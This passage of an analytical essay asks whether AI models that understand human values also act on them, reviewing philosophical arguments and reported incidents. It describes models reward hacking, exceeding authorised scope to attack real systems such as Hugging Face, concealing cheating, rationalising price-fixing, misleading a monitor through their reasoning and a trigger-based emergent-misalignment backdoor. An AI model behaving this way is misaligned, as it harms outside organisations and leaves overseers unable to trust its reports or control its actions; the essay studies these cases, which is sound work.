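Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom thinks the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Critics doubt this, since a drug addict who became far more intelligent might not keep the craving. That is true, but the thesis requires only that he could keep it. Bostrom also suggests that an artificial system might plan extremely well without having anything like human beliefs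 and desires. Critics say this builds the conclusion into the definition of intelligence.

In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection, which concerns how the thesis is used in arguments that AI could destroy humanity. These arguments also claim that a superintelligent system could escape human control. Müller and Cannon say this claim is about *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which only finds means to goals. A system that could reflect on its goals might decide that making cubes was pointless. If the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses, they can't be combined into one argument.

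One reply is that a system needs some standard by which to reflect on its goals. A cube-maker that asked itself whether to keep its goal would presumably judge the options by how many cubes each would lead to, and so keep the goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström has defended the thesis along these lines. Another reply is that instrumental intelligence may be dangerous enough. A system that is only good at planning can still work out that it will make no more cubes if someone switches it off.

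Müller and Cannon could answer that people don't reflect like this. A man who has devoted his life to getting rich may come to see it as a waste, without judging the change by how much money it will bring. Artificial systems might be able to do the same. But reflection can also lead people to fanaticism, so the ability to revise one's goals doesn't guarantee that the new goals will be good.

### Wishes and what they leave out

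People worry about whether machines will do what we mean when we ask for something, which is a more practical problem than whether they will discover the good. *AIs as Modern Genies* compares this problem to old stories in which a wish comes true exactly as worded. Tithonus gets immortality without youth, and the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house.

In 2007 Yudkowsky invented a machine to show why such wishes go wrong. The Outcome Pump resets time again and again until it gets an outcome that it doesn't reset. Its user can set how likely a reset is for each outcome. If *P*(*o*) is the ordinary probability of an outcome and *r*(*o*) is the probability of a reset when it occurs, its new probability is

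*P*′(*o*) = *P*(*o*)(1 − *r*(*o*)) / Σₓ *P*(*x*)(1 − *r*(*x*))

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. With a fair coin and reset probabilities of 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so you make a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

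Suppose, for example, that firefighters would carry her 20 metres away in one future out of 10, and an explosion would throw her 60 metres in one out of 10,000. The rescue is then 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the pump keeps one in a billion rescue futures and one in a thousand explosion futures, the explosion becomes 1,000 times as likely as the rescue. This can happen without the pump being malicious or stupid.

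In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking a wish-granting device to get your mother out of a burning building. The device might do this by blowing up the building, which throws her out. Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because she may fall out of a window and break her neck instead. You want her alive and unhurt, preferably not traumatised, and you would accept some harms to others to save her, but not all. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. This conclusion is about how much a safe wish must contain, so it applies even to a device that understands nothing.

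A natural objection is that a superintelligent AI would understand what we meant. If it can't tell the difference between making people happy and putting them all on a drug drip, it is too confused to be dangerous. If it can, we can just tell it to do what we mean. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered in 2013 that such a system would know what we meant but not care. The programmers have to give the first version a goal before it is clever enough to understand "do what we mean", so they can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write that goal. When the system later becomes clever enough, it will see exactly what they meant, but it will go on pursuing the goal they wrote.

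This answer works for the kind of system Bensinger had in mind, one that starts out simple with a goal written in code and then improves itself. Language models develop in a different order, learning how people use words like "harm" before developers train them to follow instructions. Developers can therefore start with a system that already understands the instruction, an option Bensinger's programmers lacked. But the training still has to make the model act on what it understands.

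### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then a leading model, should make people at MIRI more optimistic about one part of the problem. Readers can easily misunderstand his argument if they don't distinguish three achievements. Suppose Ann asks a household system to clear her hallway, where she keeps a box of family photographs.

- **Understanding her values.** The system can predict that Ann would be upset if it threw the photographs away. It might keep this to itself or lie about it.
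- **Stating them usably.** When developers describe a possible outcome, they get a reliable judgement of how good or bad it is, in a form that they can use to train or check another system.
- **Acting on them.** The system leaves the photographs alone.

Barnett accepted that people at MIRI had never expected superintelligent systems to have trouble *understanding* human values, but he argued that they had expected it to be hard to *state* those values in a usable form. Part of his evidence was a 2017 talk in which Soares called the story of Mickey Mouse's broom flooding the workshop a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. Because GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most ethical questions and usually did what users meant, Barnett inferred that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that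 this would make any system care about the answer.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He said the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's *preferences*, and nobody knows how to put it there. He compared better predictions to smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would be useful parts but wouldn't solve the main problem. Barnett objected that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

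If a model can already judge outcomes, developers may not need to describe human values in full in another system's preferences. They might only need to make that system pursue whatever the model rates highly, which is a much shorter instruction. Bensinger replied that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is short too, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model, unlike a stranger on the phone, can check thousands of decisions a minute with all the relevant details in front of it. But Bensinger was right that developers would still have to make a system follow the short instruction.

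Soares instead addressed how good the judgements have to be. He had expected models to find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's answers didn't surprise him. He thought that a powerful system pursuing GPT-4's idea of what is moral would still produce a bad future, because that idea would fail when pursued so forcefully.

Suppose a model judges 99.9 per cent of plans correctly, and a planner uses it to check a million plans, of which 10 are excellent and the rest are bad. The model will approve about 1,000 bad plans along with the 10 excellent ones. If the planner picks an approved plan at random, it has about a 99 per cent chance of being bad. The same model would be very useful to a person choosing between two sensible plans. Searching harder makes the problem worse if it turns up more bad plans that the model wrongly approves.

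Yudkowsky later added that nobody can connect a system directly to an abstract measure of value, so some physical thing has to do the judging. The system may learn to manipulate that thing, for example by drugging a person who presses a reward button. Barnett thought developers could probably prevent this, because checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one and they can use other AI tools to help.

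On the narrow question, Barnett seems right. Getting usable judgements about ordinary situations was easier than Soares's talk suggested, and it happened well before superintelligence. Bensinger denied that MIRI had ever considered this an important part of the problem, but that historical question matters less than the implications for future systems. GPT-4's answers about small moral dilemmas are weak evidence of how well it would judge plans that no person has ever had to judge. They also don't show what the model would do if it could gain something by ignoring its own judgements.

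### What caring could mean for a language model

Some would say that GPT-4 did more than state values, because it usually carried out requests as users intended. In the sense relevant here, a system cares about something if that thing reliably guides its behavior. By that standard, some current models may already care a little about what users want. It is harder to say whether they have desires.

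Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use existing theories of belief and desire to examine whether language models have either. Nearly all of these theories require internal representations and dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. They find the evidence for dispositions to act inconclusive, although models' behavior in games suggests that they can follow plans. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model promoting a goal.

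Chatbots play roles so easily that it is hard to tell whether they care about what people value. The same model may give careful advice to a worried parent and, a minute later, write a convincing speech for a murderer in a play. This could mean that the model has no stable concern for anyone, or that it has a stable disposition to do what users ask, which leads to very different text in these two cases.

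According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Calling a model a token predictor doesn't refute this argument, because it leaves open what determines the probabilities. If a model makes helpful replies likely because they would help the user, it seems arbitrary to say that it merely predicts helpfulness. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the possibility that there is no definite answer to whether models have beliefs and desires, because existing concepts of the mind don't clearly apply to them.

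Someone deciding whether to rely on a model can leave that issue open and ask what the model's helpful behaviour depends on. *If Anyone Builds It* compares a person who learns carpentry because she needs a table with a neighbour who enjoys it. They do the same work until the first person has her table. Likewise, a model may serve a user's interests only because doing so usually earned approval in training.

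A model can understand what people value without caring about it. Suppose a travel assistant gets its rating as soon as a client books. The cheapest flight has a 40-minute connection, and this client uses a wheelchair and would probably miss it. If the assistant recommends the flight without a warning, it may be guided more by the rating than by her interests. A warning would be some evidence that her interests guide it, though it may just have learned that warnings look good. A tester would need many such cases, including some in which the helpful choice has a downside for the model and it has no reason to think anyone is checking. Developers have reported models acting against intentions that the models could state correctly.

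### Whether benevolence needs understanding

Even if understanding doesn't bring benevolence, benevolence may require understanding. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, argue that it often does. A system has *weak alignment* if its training or instructions make it behave in line with human values without understanding them. For example, it can protect privacy by refusing to disclose anything on a list of personal data. *Strong alignment* requires that the system

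1. understand what human values are;
2. be able to reason about what people and other agents intend;
3. be able to represent what effects actions will have.

A list may not be enough for a system to understand a value such as dignity. Nobody can list in advance everything that might humiliate someone, so the system has to recognise threats to dignity in new situations.

A strongly aligned system is not necessarily benevolent, despite the name. The trickster who robs the widower, for example, probably meets all three conditions for strong alignment. Khamassi and colleagues distinguish *moral competence*, which is understanding human values, from *moral agency*, which also involves having intentions and making moral decisions. They accept that a system could meet all three conditions and still do harm, either because it intends to harm the people it serves or because it ranks values differently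 than they do.

Some useful systems need no moral understanding. An autopilot keeps passengers safe without representing that there are any passengers, because engineers can specify in advance what a safe flight is. This approach works less well when engineers can't specify the goal in advance. Caring about people isn't enough without understanding them either, since a host who wants a guest to enjoy dinner but doesn't know about her nut allergy may serve food that puts her in hospital.

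Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three gave good answers to three questions that mentioned dignity, including one about a policeman who orders an Indian man off the pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. They did much worse on four requests where a threat to someone's dignity or well-being was only implied. The researchers counted nine of the 12 responses to these requests as failures, two as mixed and one as a success.

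These models are now old, and four requests are too few to say much about models in general. As with questions that lack information, a model may have missed the problem or noticed it and answered anyway. More knowledge of human values could fix the first kind of failure but not the second, which depends on what guides the reply.

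## Evidence from models that know what is wanted and do something else

When a model breaks an instruction, its behavior alone may not show whether it failed to understand the instruction or understood it and was guided by something else. If a house-sitter opens a drawer that the owner asked her to leave shut, she may have thought he meant a different drawer, or she may have understood him and opened it out of curiosity.

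### Telling misunderstanding from disregard

Asking the house-sitter afterwards doesn't settle it, because she would say "I thought you meant the other one" in either case. Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer, as Claude did with its sum, and their replies depend on how the question is worded. Claude Opus 4.7 once broke into a real company's system during a security exercise. Anthropic later reran parts of the exercise and asked the model whether it was authorised. It said yes in 75 per cent of its replies. When asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. The second question practically supplied the answer, so the concession doesn't show what the model had understood while acting.

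What a model writes before it acts is better evidence. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues and checked whether their written reasoning revealed that they had used them. When a model needed the reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that it had done so. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative about complicated acts. If a model writes that something is forbidden and then does it, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the reason, but if it writes that the thing is allowed, it may have misunderstood or may be making excuses.

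Experiments can help with the second case. If the house-sitter misunderstood, a clearer request should stop her. If she understood and didn't care, a clearer request will change little, but what is in the drawer and whether anyone will find out may matter a great deal. Researchers can make both kinds of change for a model by giving it better information about its limits or changing what it gains from crossing them.

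### Exploiting a test's scoring

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. In June 2025 METR reported that leading models, including OpenAI's o3, did this on programming and AI research tasks. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might interfere with how the test measured the program's speed. When asked, the models acknowledged that this was not what the user wanted.

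Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's figures for how often reward hacking occurred with different instructions.

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 70% |

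If the model had failed because it wasn't told what was wanted, the added instructions should have helped a lot, but none clearly did. The differences may be chance. Judging by the round figures, each instruction was probably tried about 20 times, which would put 80 and 70 per cent only two attempts apart.

These instructions can still be misunderstood, because a model has to work out what the designer had in mind and what counts as cheating, and it may count a clever exploit as a legitimate solution. An instruction that named the exploit and forbade it would be a better test. Rogero reports that Kunvar Thaman found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes and suggested that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Some of those models may have believed that the exploits were legitimate.

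A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, changed the incentives instead. The researchers trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards. When these conflicted, the model strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and increasingly so as training went on. This is better evidence of disregard for what people want than METR's table, because the model had information about both and still followed the grader.

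Later models have continued to exploit tests. In METR's report on February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. According to Rogero, two studies found that more capable models generally reward hack more, each with an exception for one developer's models, and a third found the opposite. If reward hacking were mainly a failure to understand instructions, it should have declined fairly steadily as models got better at understanding them.

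### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

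| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The first measures how long a task the model will complete in the way the testers wanted, and the last measures how long a task it can get credit for by any means. When the model cheated on a task, neither estimate shows whether it could have completed the task honestly.

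Cheating alone doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol knew the rules, and METR says the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. Concealment is stronger evidence that it did, because there is little reason to hide something one believes is allowed. METR noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide the evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

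### Stated values and choices

Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a simulated business task, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Anthropic says the model rationalised what it did. This is close to what people usually mean by failing to live up to one's values. The model knew that price-fixing was unethical, at least in the sense that it could say so, but this knowledge did not determine what it did.

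A larger set of answers comes from an unreleased Anthropic research model that had attacked real systems during an exercise. Researchers stopped it at various points and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 cases it went on with the task anyway.

The model had only said what it would do *if* the target was real, so the 93 per cent figure doesn't by itself show hypocrisy. It usually went on to argue that the target was simulated, or it narrowed what it planned to do. Someone who says "I would never shoot a real person" and then fires at a cardboard target has not contradicted herself. The model did something worse when it lacked good grounds for thinking its targets were fake, which was most of the time.

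### Narrow training that makes a model broadly harmful

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The training data contained nothing about politics or human extinction. Yet the model gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans.

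Training on 6,000 pieces of code is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of what people value. In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and its harmful answers to other questions then also depended on the trigger. Because the model still answered decently without the trigger, it still had the knowledge to do so, and the training had changed which of its abilities guided the answer.

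The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly harmful. The effect therefore depended on whether writing the code betrayed the user or did what the user had asked, not just on the code itself.

Anthropic found a similar pattern with reward hacking. In Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, worked better. The model may still exploit the test, but it no longer learns to act against its instructions. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research has found gaps in the method.

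Both results suggest that a model's understanding of what users want can affect what it learns from an act. A model with no idea what users wanted could not have learned different things from acting against their wishes and from following them. Understanding users' intentions made these models safer when they were following instructions in training, and probably made them worse when they were not.

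### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

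Many of the agents had tasks that, by accident, were impossible to solve in the intended way. They wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could get a passing score anyway. An AI classifier found that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour had expressed interest in the scoring program or in access to it. Some also wanted to help their "peers", even if their own tasks suffered.

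The agents attacked a company because they misunderstood how they would be scored. They believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them if they had not used the intended method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents already had a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks.

But the agents understood their limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Hardly any considered alerting a human, and none did so.

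METR concludes that ethical doubts only rarely limited what the agents did. In one case, an agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. In another, an agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). There was far too much text for people to read it all, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and for some questions they checked only 10 to 30 records. The overall proportions are therefore uncertain. The quotations are harder to dismiss because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do.

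The attack would be much harder to interpret without the agents' written reasoning. If a developer reported only that a model had exceeded its authorised scope, the model might have misjudged where its authority ended, or it might have known and carried on anyway. Distinguishing the two would require the model's reasoning or a comparison of its behaviour under clearer and vaguer limits.

### Claude models that reached real organisations

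Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the Claude incidents began when Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other and left a test environment connected to the internet. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computer. Their instructions did not specify which systems were in scope and wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Four models ended up inside real organisations' systems.

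Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

For this assessment, researchers restarted three of the models from points in the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them.

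| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | No clear change in behaviour |
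| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Stopped in 0%, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |

Opus 4.7 mostly misunderstood what it was allowed to do. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its website was reachable from the test network and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. The model changed its behaviour in response to evidence about permission, but not evidence about whether the company was real. It was also careless, questioning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

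The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to a fresh copy of the model, the copy judged that 66 per cent of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31 per cent for the original. The original model stopped when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in few of the reruns, which suggests this was partly luck.

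Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to explain as a simple misunderstanding. It published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, while writing that everything was simulated. Fresh copies of the model judged 79 per cent of the evidence it had seen to be signs of real systems, but during the incident it clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. In one experiment, hints that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it said this might be so from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it continued about as often.

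Researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, and 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A simple misunderstanding shouldn't return so quickly while the model can still read the correction.

In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, Mythos 5 had the ability to recognise a real system, but that ability had a weak hold on its reasoning once it was committed to a plan. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, and distinguishes it from *recklessness*, the tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. It is therefore too simple to say that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. A driver who is late for a train might persuade himself that a red light was still amber, and sincerely say so. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 were like the same man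 as a passenger in no hurry, who would have seen red.

Using one interpretability tool, Anthropic also found signs that Mythos 5 internally represented the environment as real in 44 of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation. The tool can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

The case also shows how written reasoning can mislead an observer. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

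### Better understanding and better conduct

Some of the same experiments support the view that better understanding leads to better behaviour. Opus 4.7 stopped once it had a clear message that it lacked permission, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped when told unambiguously that the system was real. The fourth model in the incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6, tried to abandon its task eight times after making its target unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented it. When researchers gave the research model a way to give up without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. These models were not determined to do harm, and part of the danger came from a task they could neither complete nor leave.

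Newer Claude models also did better than Mythos 5 when researchers restarted the incidents from points just before a harmful action. Mythos 5.1 more often said that the systems were real and usually declined to continue. Opus 5 improved less consistently, and almost never stopped in the research model's incident.

Anthropic then tested the models from the beginning in simulated versions of such tasks. The first column of figures is for security exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope, and the second is for tasks that a model could complete only by testing or crossing the boundary of its environment.

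| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the first test, the newer models did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. They behaved better than Mythos 5 partly because they reached that conclusion less often. Since the conclusion was correct, this looks more like caution than a better grasp of the facts. The newer models were also less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude that the environment was simulated, so their view of the facts does not explain the whole improvement.

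Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so such training may account for some of the change. It also found that none of eight models, including these three, attacked a simulated Hugging Face, while a version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. The two versions presumably had similar knowledge of what testers want, so the difference is better evidence about what training rewards than about understanding.

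A developer ran these tests on its own models, using an automated system that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use. Good results are also hard to interpret if a model can tell when it is being tested. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says that if future models misbehave much less, it could become more worried that they have learned to avoid detection, and outside testers could not rule that out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.
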